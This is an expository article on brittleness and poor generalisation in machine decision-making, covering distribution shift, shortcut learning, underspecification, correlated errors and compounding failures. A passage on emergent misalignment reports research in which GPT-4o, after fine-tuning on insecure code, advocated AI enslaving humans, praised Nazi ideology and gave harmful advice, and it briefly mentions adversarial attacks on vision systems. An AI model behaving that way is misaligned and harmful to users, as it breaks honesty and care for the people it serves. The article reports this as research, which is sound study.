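# Brittleness and poor generalisation in machine decision-making, compared with human judgement

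## What machine decisions assume about the world

In machine decision-making, a computer program produces an answer, such as a diagnosis, a price, a route or a signal to brake, that a person or another machine then acts on. Critics' two standing complaints are that these programs generalise poorly and are brittle. A program generalises poorly if it does well on cases like those it learned from but badly on cases that differ. It is brittle, in the broad sense, if it fails abruptly after a change that a competent person would cope with. Both complaints concern a gap between the world and the assumptions behind the program.

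### Learning from examples

Suppose a baker wants to forecast how many loaves will sell tomorrow. The baker has a record of 1,000 past days, each with the weekday, the weather, whether the schools were open and how many loaves sold. A learning algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the numerical settings of a very flexible formula until its outputs are close to the recorded sales. The training distribution is the mix of cases in that record, including how often each kind occurs.

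A close fit to the record proves little, because a program could fit it perfectly by storing every day and looking it up. Practitioners therefore might fit the algorithm to 800 days of training data and hold back the other 200 as test data. If the forecast lands within ten loaves of the truth on 180 of the 200 test days, the baker can estimate that it will be that accurate on 90% of future days. The standard error of this estimate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about two percentage points.

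All of this rests on an assumption that statisticians call "i.i.d.", short for independent and identically distributed. "Identically distributed" means that every day, past or future, is drawn from the same fixed distribution P, like a ball from one large urn. "Independent" means that no draw changes the chances of any other, so the probability of a series of days is the product of their individual probabilities: P(z₁, …, zₙ) = P(z₁) × … × P(zₙ). If both hold, the test days are a fair sample of the future. But the assumption is made for convenience rather than derived from evidence about bakeries, and it can fail in three ways.

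New cases can come from a different distribution than the training cases, a problem called distribution shift. For example, an office block opens across the street, or the baker takes the program to a second shop in a student quarter. The new days then come from some other distribution Q, but the 90% figure applies to P. Splitting the old record at random into training and test days cannot reveal the shift, because both sets come from P.

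The cases can also depend on one another. A bus strike keeps customers away for a week, and people who stock up on Friday buy nothing on Saturday. Each day may still be a draw from P, but the errors arrive in clusters. Two hundred test days that include long runs of similar days carry less information than 200 independent draws, so the two-point margin is too narrow. Clustering can also make the same error rate more harmful, since a bakery that can survive one bad day in ten may fail after ten in a row.

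Finally, the program's own output can change the cases. If the forecast is 80 loaves, the baker bakes 80 and sells out by noon. The record for that day shows 80 sales, although customers would have bought 110. The low forecast therefore looks perfect, and a program that learns from the record will keep forecasting too little. Such events are self-affecting, and the mathematical theory of them is called performative prediction. Unlike in the other two cases, there is no fixed P independent of what the program does.

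### Reasoning in steps

Some decision programs reason, meaning that they draw conclusions in explicit steps rather than only mapping a case to an answer. Machine reasoning comes in two forms.

The older form of machine decision-making combines rules with search. A program generates candidate solutions, and rules written by human experts eliminate most of them. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) gives the example of Dendral, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, the limits of three-dimensional space alone left 42,867,912 possible structures. Rules about chemical bonds cut these to 14,715,814, and rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrograph cut them to 1,284,792. First principles of chemistry reduced the number to 1,074,648, and rules for interpreting magnetic resonance data then left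 one. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that a program's success depends mostly on its knowledge and rather little on clever searching. They thought that for many useful tasks, a program needed only 50 to 1,000 if-then rules to reach the level of a competent practitioner.

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s were built on this plan. The best known was MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. Each of its rules had a pattern and an action. The program compared the pattern with its stored facts about the case. If they matched, it filled in the rule's variables and carried out the action; otherwise, it tried another rule. It repeated this cycle throughout the consultation, from the first question to the recommended antibiotic.

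The newer form is found in language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next word of a text. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes how developers turn such a model into a "reasoning model", a type that began with OpenAI's o1. Developers first train the model further on problems with step-by-step solutions written by people. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own solutions and training strengthens whatever scores well. The score may come from a second model that imitates human rankings or, in mathematics and programming, from software that checks the answer. In use, the model writes out intermediate steps, and each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can split up a problem, try an approach and abandon it after an error. Kempt and Lavie cite a 2024 result by Merrill and Sabharwal that intermediate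 steps enlarge the class of problems such a model can solve.

Expert systems and reasoning models both depend on assumptions about the world. The term "i.i.d." hardly applies to expert systems, because they did not learn from a sample, but their builders made a comparable assumption that future cases would fit the vocabulary and rules they had written. A reasoning model learns from examples how to write its steps, so its reasoning also has a training distribution. Kempt and Lavie argue that what these models do counts as reasoning, but that it is brittle because it lacks grounding and common sense.

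### Where the word "brittle" comes from

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, wrote that expert systems were "brittle" because they lacked the common sense of any ordinary person. He meant that the programs were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind, and that they usually gave no sign of having reached their limits.

McCarthy's test case was MYCIN. Used as intended, the program scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease when they had to work in the same format. It did worse at the limits of its knowledge. MYCIN was finished before Legionnaires' disease was understood, and a physician who typed in the new bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". A physician who entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines got a recommendation of two weeks of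 tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before then.

MYCIN's cholera answer is much worse than its failure on Legionnaires' disease, because the physician can see when the program has stopped but can't tell the cholera advice from good advice. McCarthy traced MYCIN's limits partly to what it could represent, which included bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Without a representation of death, the program could not consider whether a disease would kill the patient before the drug worked. McCarthy expected the physician to know that the diarrhoea needed its own treatment, so in practice the user's common sense made up for what the program lacked.

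Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed that an expert system often owes its success to its narrow focus. The narrowness that critics complained about was therefore not simply a mistake, since users admired the systems for the same quality.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, described brittleness as failure on problems that the builders had not foreseen, and counted it among the main limits on large software in general. Their remedy was Cyc, a planned ten-year project to build a huge store of everyday facts. They based the idea on how people fall back on weaker but more general knowledge when their specialist knowledge runs out. In a later paper, Lenat and Feigenbaum gave the example of an engineer with a faulty circuit of an unfamiliar type, who can try general electronics, then experience with the same manufacturer's other products, then switching the circuit off and on, and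 finally hitting it. A skin-disease program has no general knowledge to fall back on, so it might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body.

Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that expert systems perform on a high plateau until their knowledge ends, and then drop off it. People drop too, but "their plateau is much broader and their fall is more graceful". Engineers use the term graceful degradation for performance that worsens gradually as conditions become less familiar. Brittleness concerns how suddenly performance falls, which is separate from how far it falls. If a bread forecast's typical error grows from 5 loaves to 10 and then 20 as the weather gets stranger, the forecast generalises poorly but is not brittle, and the baker can see the problem developing. A forecast whose error stays at 5 until the first snowfall, when it suddenly predicts zero, is brittle, even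 if snow is so rare that its average error is the lower of the two.

John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, proposed a different solution: let the program learn its own rules. In his "learning classifier system", as Forrest and Mitchell (2016) explain, a population of if-then rules competes to respond to each situation. Rules that lead to a reward gain strength and pass part of that gain back to the earlier rules that helped produce it. A genetic algorithm also combines good rules into new ones, which have little influence in familiar situations but can take effect in novel ones. In a passage from their 1986 book *Induction*, quoted in Bull's *Learning Classifier Systems*, Holland and his co-authors claimed that such mechanisms could learn and perform without the brittleness of most expert systems.

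Neither cure for brittleness worked as promised. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) judged that Cyc and its relatives had not produced a robust system with general common sense. They gave a good reason, which is that a system can store a vast number of everyday facts and still fail to use the right one when it is needed. Machine learning came to dominate the field, but learned systems were also criticised as brittle.

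### Three senses of one word

Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data, became the dominant kind of machine learning. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) described both expert systems and deep-learning systems as "brittle", but for different reasons. Expert systems were brittle, on her account, because the experts relied on subconscious knowledge that never made it into the rules. Deep-learning systems were brittle because they made unpredictable errors in situations unlike their training data. Often they had learned shortcuts, which are cues that give right answers in the training data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. By this time, "brittle" had at least three meanings.

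In its original sense, brittleness is failure on challenges just beyond a system's expertise. Brachman and Levesque use the word this way and say that it applies to trained systems as much as to those of the 1980s. This sense overlaps heavily with poor generalisation, because a trained system's expertise is whatever it learned from its training distribution, so being beyond its expertise is nearly the same as being outside that distribution. Brittleness also implies that performance drops suddenly and without warning.

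A second meaning of brittleness is sensitivity to tiny changes of input that, to a person, leave the case the same. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, recounts how Evtimov and colleagues put four small black and white stickers on a stop sign and a vision algorithm classified it as a 45-miles-per-hour speed limit sign. Su, Vargas and Sakurai got an algorithm to mislabel an object by changing a single pixel. In both studies, which date from the 2010s, the researchers deliberately searched for a change that would cause an error. The results prove that such changes existed for the vision systems of the time, but not how often one would occur by accident. Still, the failures do not seem to come from a lack of expertise about road signs.

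The third and loosest meaning is breakdown when events are linked or affect themselves. Cummings's discussion of brittleness includes a crash between a driverless shuttle and a tractor-trailer. The truck's driver backed up very slowly to gain room, expecting the vehicle behind to back up too, as a human driver would have. The shuttle had no rule for this and could not drive in reverse. Each vehicle's right move depended on the other's. McCarthy had noticed the same gap in MYCIN, although he did not call it brittleness. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of his lecture, he pointed out that MYCIN computed a treatment from the facts about the patient but did not predict what the treatment would do. It also did not represent the doctor, so it could not account for how its advice would change what the doctor did next.

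Authors switch between these meanings, sometimes within a page. Cummings first defines brittleness as an inability to generalise or adapt outside a narrow set of assumptions, and a few paragraphs later as failure to recognise an object after "some small perturbation". Her example of lane markings half covered by snow would fit either definition. Mitchell discusses shortcuts and engineered perturbations in the same paragraph.

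This looseness matters because different failures need different repairs. When a system fails at the edge of its range, engineers usually collect more examples from beyond it. Cummings doubts that they can collect enough, but the approach does address the problem. More sales records of the same kind would not help the baker whose low forecasts keep emptying the shelves. McCarthy's cholera patient fits two of the meanings at once. His case lies just outside MYCIN's expertise, and it also involves two linked processes, since the antibiotic is killing the bacteria while the loss of fluids is killing him. Adding a rule about cholera would have saved him, but the program would still have had no way to represent whether a drug will work before the disease kills the patient.

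## Poor generalisation outside the training data

Researchers measure how poorly a program generalises by comparing its error rate on cases like those it learned from with its error rate on new kinds of cases. They also study what could keep the two rates close.

### The error gap

Let h be the rule that a program has learned, x the facts it receives about a case and y the correct answer. A loss function ℓ gives each answer a penalty, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error under the training distribution P is the average penalty over the cases in P, each counted as often as it occurs:

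err(h, P) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], where (x, y) comes from P

The expected error under the deployment distribution Q, written err(h, Q), is the same average over the cases the program handles in use. The gap is err(h, Q) − err(h, P).

A program's error rate can rise even when neither the program nor the people it makes predictions about have changed. Suppose the baker's forecast misses by more than ten loaves on 6% of ordinary days and 46% of football match days. If one day in ten is a match day, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 46% = 10%. If the local stadium then starts to host a match every second day, the error rate rises to 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 46% = 26%, although customers behave the same as before on each kind of day.

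This is covariate shift, in which how often each input occurs changes but the link from input to answer, P(y | x), stays the same. It does harm only where the learned rule was already weak, so a forecast that handled match days well would have lost no accuracy.

In label shift, the frequency of each answer, P(y), changes, but the distribution of cases with that answer, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, a program that reads chest X-rays might flag 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. In a ward where half the patients have pneumonia, 90% of its flags are correct. In a screening clinic where 5% have it, the program flags 45 of the 50 sick people and 95 of the 950 healthy ones in every 1,000 screened, so only 32% of its flags are correct. The overall error rate is 10% in both places, so an engineer who checked only that rate would miss that most of the clinic's flags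 are false.

Concept shift is a change in the right answer for the same input. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) describe a spam filter that learns from existing users' email and then serves a new user. This works if users mostly agree about what counts as spam. If the new user likes newsletters that everyone else deletes, no rule based only on the message can be right for everyone. Concept shift is the hardest of these changes to notice, because the new user's inbox may look just like everyone else's until he starts marking messages.

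### What the theory guarantees

Ben-David and colleagues asked how badly a rule learned from P can do on Q when the engineer has correct answers only for P. Their main result covers rules that answer yes or no. It states that the error on Q is at most the error on P, plus a measure of the distance between the two distributions, plus the error of the best compromise between them:

err(h, Q) ≤ err(h, P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

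The distance d depends on H, the set of rules that the learning algorithm can choose from. Any two rules in H disagree on some fraction of cases under P and some fraction under Q. The distance d is twice the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of rules. A change in the cases therefore affects d only if it changes how often some pair of rules disagrees. Engineers can estimate d without knowing any correct answers by training a classifier to tell cases from P and cases from Q apart. A more accurate classifier indicates a larger distance.

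The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, err(h*, P) + err(h*, Q), that any single rule h* in H achieves. It captures concept shift. If the new user disagrees with everyone else on 20% of otherwise identical email, any filter will be wrong on that 20% for either the new user or everyone else, so λ is at least 0.2.

The error of h on Q is at most the error of h* on Q plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on Q. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on P. Their rate of disagreement on P is at most the sum of their errors on P. Combining these inequalities proves the bound.

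The bound gives only an upper limit on the error, and λ depends on the correct answers for Q, which the engineer doesn't have. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a term of this kind as "nonestimable" and apparently unavoidable in such bounds. The engineer therefore has to assume that λ is small, which amounts to assuming that a good common rule exists.

Estimating d from samples also adds a correction, which grows with the richness of H. If H has a VC dimension of 1,000, its rules can label some set of 1,000 cases in every possible way. With 10,000 unlabelled samples from each distribution and 95% confidence, the correction for such an H is more than 5. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound then guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes independent samples from two fixed distributions, so it does not apply when the program itself keeps changing Q.

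Some methods try to shrink d by making the program rely on features that look alike in both distributions. But *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out that these methods also change λ, and nothing ensures that λ stays small. Using them can therefore be worse than doing nothing. *Domain adaptation in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets* describes how Wang and colleagues used one of these methods to transfer knowledge from product photos to real-world photos. Accuracy on the real-world photos fell by 10% because the lighting, angles and backgrounds differed too much.

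### Shortcuts

A program can learn a rule that fails outside its training data even when a better rule was available. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) offered an explanation in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network learned to go by position. When the stars and moons appeared elsewhere, its accuracy fell to chance. People expect a classifier to go by shape, but nothing in the training pictures indicated this.

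A shortcut starts with a cue in the training data that happens to go with the right answer, as grass goes with cows. The learning algorithm strengthens any cue that separates the categories, whether or not it is part of what makes a cow a cow. Some cues are easier than others for a given network to pick up, and once an easy cue gets the training cases right, little error is left to drive further learning. The cows in the held-out test data also stand on grass, so the test does not expose the shortcut.

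Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the picture. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, it could predict the disease reasonably well from the hospital alone.

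Suppose an engineer must choose between two rules for telling cows from camels in pictures. The first uses the background, labelling grass "cow" and sand "camel". It is right for 95% of the training pictures but only 10% of the new ones, which come from dry farms and green zoos. The second uses the animal's shape and makes some mistakes in both sets.

| Rule | Accuracy on P | Accuracy on Q |
|---|---|---|
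| Background | 95% | 10% |
| Shape | 92% | 92% |

An ordinary held-out test comes from P, so the background rule scores three points higher. A bigger test would make the engineer more confident in the wrong rule, because with 10,000 held-out pictures a three-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet the background rule loses its advantage once about 3.5% of the pictures in use come from Q, since its accuracy is then 0.95 − 0.85 × 0.035, or about 0.92.

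Combining the two cues doesn't help either. When they disagree in the training pictures, the background is right more often than the shape. If each cue is as reliable for cows as for camels, the combination that scores best on P classifies by the background alone.

The bound also doesn't show which rule is better. If the two rules make their errors independently, they disagree on 12.2% of the pictures in P and 83.6% of those in Q, so ½d is 0.714. The shape rule has the lowest combined error on P and Q, so λ is 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16. The bound then limits the error on Q to 0.05 + 0.714 + 0.16 = 0.924 for the background rule and 0.954 for the shape rule. Both limits are correct, as the true errors are 0.90 and 0.08. But the worse rule has the lower limit, because only the error on P differs between rules in H, while d and λ are the same for all of them. To find the shortcut, the engineer needs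 some pictures in which the background and the animal don't match.

### Equal scores, different programs

In the cow example, the shortcut wins because it scores higher on P. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure and cites a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. If the background had matched the animal in only 92% of the training pictures, however, the two rules would have tied, and an accident of training would have decided which one the engineer got.

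D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different programs with about equally good held-out scores. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an infectious period of D days. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give growth of 0.2 per day, as do β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both pairs fit the first weeks equally well. At the peak, however, about 30% of the population is infected at once if D = 10, and less than 5% if D = 2. In the simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the forecast depended on the arbitrary value of D from which the fitting procedure started.

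They found the same thing in real data. They used records from the UK Biobank, a large health study, to build 1,000 programs that predicted eye pressure, partly from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so a program can use any one of a cluster to stand for the rest, and the 1,000 programs used different ones. All did about equally well on held-out British data. Their results varied far more on people whom the study classed as "non-British", and a program's rank on the British data barely predicted its rank on this second group (a correlation of 0.135).

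Another test used ten programs that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. They differed only in the random values used to start the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The study was small, with ten programs and 287 photographs from the new camera, but chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large (p = 0.007).

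D'Amour and colleagues tested 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Average accuracy fell from 76% on ordinary pictures to 20% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation between copies of just 2.4 points. If a mismatch between training and use were the whole problem, identically trained programs should show the same defects, so the variation between copies is good evidence that underspecification exists. But it does not account for most of the loss, nearly all of which was common to every copy.

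### A "transferability crisis" in biology

The programs in these studies date from 2020 or earlier, but biologists still make the same complaint. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray argue in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (*PLOS Biology*, 2026) that researchers treat benchmark scores as proof that a model will work elsewhere. The scores prove this only if the test images vary in the same ways as the images the model is used on. In photographs of wild animals taken by motion-triggered cameras, they argue, the distance, angle, background and other species present can combine in too many ways for any test set to cover.

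In *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise 58 species or groups of species. They used about 3 million images from 18 studies in ten US states, with a random 90% for training and 10% for testing, so the same studies supplied both sets. The network identified 96.8% of the test images correctly. On four collections from elsewhere in North America, it got 91.3% right in Saskatchewan, 36.3% in Missouri, and 56.2% and 50.7% on two other US collections.

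The 36% is the worst of four results, and the best was not far below the original score. Tabak and colleagues also found that accuracy on new collections rose with the number of studies in the training data. A simpler network, which only detected whether an image contained an animal, scored 97.3% on familiar data and 91% to 94% in South Africa, Tanzania and New Zealand. The results support a narrower conclusion than "crisis", but still a worrying one. A network that scored 97% on held-out data scored anywhere from 36% to 91% in new places, and the held-out score did not indicate where in that range a result would fall.

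O'Shea-Wheller and Murray suggest that most, if not all, current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside tightly constrained settings. They examine too few cases to establish this, but their practical advice doesn't depend on it. They want researchers to publish their test images and say under what conditions a score should hold, and they want journals to require links to tools that let readers try a model on their own labelled images.

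These failures are also hard to see from the output. In the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think*, Murray warned that a wildlife classifier can work badly and still seem very confident. Part of the reason is that a classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers. *Is conservation AI ready?*, a study of species identification in Colombia, explains that a classifier may label an animal missing from its list as the most similar species, unless its designers included an "unknown" option. A skin-disease program makes the same kind of mistake when it diagnoses measles in a rusty car.

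### When the training data are most of the web

One objection is that these examples are out of date. A network trained on data from 18 camera-trap studies will predictably do worse on a nineteenth, but developers train large language models on much of what people have put online, so perhaps little is left outside their training distribution.

Broader training data help because they cover more of the world, and Tabak and colleagues saw this benefit even with 18 studies. But more data do not automatically remove shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues observed that very large datasets still contain systematic biases, since cows will mostly stand on grass however many photographs one collects. Data from the web also leave out things like a clinic's private records and anything that happens after training ends.

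A case can be new even if its topic is familiar. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and a database could describe every one, but those genes form about 200 million pairs, and the effect of changing two at once may not be the sum of their separate effects. *Some AI tools don't understand biology yet* (Ars Technica, 2025) reports a test in which researchers used several large biology models to predict what happens when pairs of genes are altered. Every model had a substantially larger error than a formula that just adds the two separate effects, and the models rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other. The test illustrates how combinations can be new, but it used specialised biology models rather than chatbots, so it doesn't show that language models fail on such combinations.

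A problem can also differ from the training data in its length or its rules. No collection of text contains more than a tiny fraction of the possible sums of two 20-digit numbers. A program that has seen millions of sums in ordinary base-ten arithmetic, where 27 + 65 is 92, may have seen very few in base nine, where 27 + 65 is 103.

A program may still handle cases unlike those in its training data. One that has learned how to carry digits can add numbers of any length and needs only a small change to work in base nine, while one that has learned typical answers can do neither. Neither the size of the training data nor theory shows which of these a program has learned. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) note in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that no guarantees are available for out-of-distribution generalisation in the general case.

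### Lessons that spread too far

Programs can carry over too much from their training to new cases, as well as too little. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that labelled an abstract pattern "guitar" with high certainty, presumably because it contained the curves or strings they had learned to detect. The researchers concluded that such networks do generalise, but not in the direction people intend.

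*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), first released in February 2025, describes a much stranger example, called emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further on a small specialised dataset. This held 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no comment about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But on questions unrelated to programming, it also claimed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave harmful advice. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this sense, compared with none from the original model. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

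In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. The insecure code alone therefore cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers matters. A hidden security hole looks like an attempt to harm the user, and the model seems to have learned something closer to "be harmful" than "write this kind of code".

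Both lessons fit the 6,000 examples, so this looks like another case of underspecification, but which one the model learns does not seem to be accidental. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule on one narrow task to see whether the model would learn a narrower lesson. They found no strong runs that fitted the training data equally well and behaved better in general. They could also use the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would draw bad answers. This suggests that the earlier training had already linked some kinds of behaviour.

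The spread is also uneven. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers when they asked for replies in the format of the training data, such as Python code. So the same model generalised too broadly, because what it learned spread far beyond the original subject, and too narrowly, because its behaviour still depended on superficial similarity to the training examples.

Betley and colleagues did not run the experiment on people, so the claim that a human programmer would have learned only the narrow lesson is reasonable but untested. People also overgeneralise. Ilievski and colleagues count stereotyping as an example, and compare it with the false statements that language models produce when they replace specific facts with plausible ones.

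## Events that depend on one another

A program can do serious damage even on the kinds of cases it learned from. An error rate is an average, and the same average can describe scattered harmless errors or one disaster. Which occurs depends on whether the events are interconnected, meaning that one outcome or error changes the chance of others.

### Errors that arrive together

Suppose a bank's program approves 1,000 loans a year, and 5% of its approvals are errors because the borrower defaults. The bank expects 50 bad loans and can survive 100.

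If the errors are independent, the number of errors has variance np(1 − p) = 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 47.5. The standard deviation is the square root of this, or about 7. A year with 100 bad loans would be about seven standard deviations above the average, which practically never happens.

Now suppose that each pair of loans has a correlation of ρ = 0.1, on a scale where 0 means that one default is no guide to another and 1 means that the two always default together. The variance becomes

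np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 47.5 × 100.9 ≈ 4,793

and the standard deviation is about 69. A correlation of 0.1 is hard to notice between any two loans, but 1,000 loans form 499,500 pairs.

Suppose 2.7% of the loans go bad in nine years out of ten, and 25.7% go bad in the tenth, perhaps because of a recession. The average is still 5%, but the tenth year brings about 257 bad loans and the bank fails. If an engineer tested the program on a random sample of loans from all ten years, it would score about 95%, just as it would if the errors were independent.

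Making more loans doesn't protect the bank either. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the share of bad loans falls from 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 loans to 0.07 for 100,000. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, it stays at about 6.9 points however many loans the bank makes.

Correlation also weakens safety checks. If two programs each miss 5% of frauds and their errors are independent, 0.25% of frauds get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, about 0.7% do, nearly three times as many.

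### Many users of one model

When many organisations rely on the same program, they all make its errors at once. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that grow a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can do harm even without a sudden failure of that kind. In their main example, hiring, an algorithm may rank applicants more accurately than any one firm's staff, which gives each firm a reason to adopt it. But if every firm uses the same ranking, they all underrate the same good applicants. The average quality of hiring decisions can therefore fall even though each evaluation has become more accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan identified conditions under which this can happen, and did not claim that monoculture always does harm.

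Using models from different companies may help less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

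Kim and colleagues also used real CVs to simulate a job market in which each of 20 firms ranked the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a model picked at random from a varied set, about 20% got none.

Some of this agreement is harmless, since every firm should turn down an applicant who can't do the job. Some mistakes are also easier to make than others, so even models with nothing in common would often share them. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on how one expects independent models to behave, and on which models and questions one includes. That matters for explaining the agreement, but it matters less when one model is used to check another, because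 the checking model will miss a shared error whatever its cause. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones.

### Tight coupling and the flash crash

Errors can also spread from one part of a system to another. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called a system tightly coupled if it has so little slack that trouble in one part reaches the others before anyone can step in. He argued that if such a system is also so complex that its parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, serious accidents will happen now and then even with good equipment and careful staff.

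*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and other engineers at Google, describes a similar problem, which it sums up as "changing anything changes everything". Suppose the baker's forecast always runs ten loaves low, and a second program that orders flour has learned to add enough for ten more. If an engineer corrects the forecast, the second program will still add the extra flour, and the baker will have too much.

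On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour, an event now called the flash crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These futures follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company left the sale to an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. But volume is a poor guide to how many buyers are left, because it can also rise when traders hurriedly pass contracts to one another. A rule like this then sells even faster.

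High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within very short periods, absorbed some of the first sales. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares or funds, which spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. The waiting orders to buy then covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. Falling share prices also triggered stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

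At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they had nearly recovered. The pause probably helped by weakening the link between one sale and the next, since it gave buyers a moment to return in between.

The crash did not require any program to malfunction. The selling algorithm followed its instructions, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. Short-term traders as a group never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Researchers have since disagreed about how aggressively the algorithm sold. Because the algorithm followed a simple fixed rule, the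 crash is evidence about coupling rather than machine learning.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A single program's errors can build up over a long task. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, the whole task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this calculation around. If p is the success rate per step, the number of steps that a program can complete with probability s is

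H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

A program whose accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.9% can handle tasks ten times as long, even though the improvement looks tiny on a test of single steps.

The formula assumes that the success rate stays the same throughout. In practice it may fall after an error, because the error puts the program in an unfamiliar situation. Ross and Bagnell studied this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), which looks at programs that learn by copying an expert. For example, a program might learn to steer from recordings of a good driver who keeps the car in the middle of the road. Once the program lets the car drift towards the edge, it causes a distribution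 shift, because it must now steer from views that are missing from the recordings. It then steers worse, and the car drifts further.

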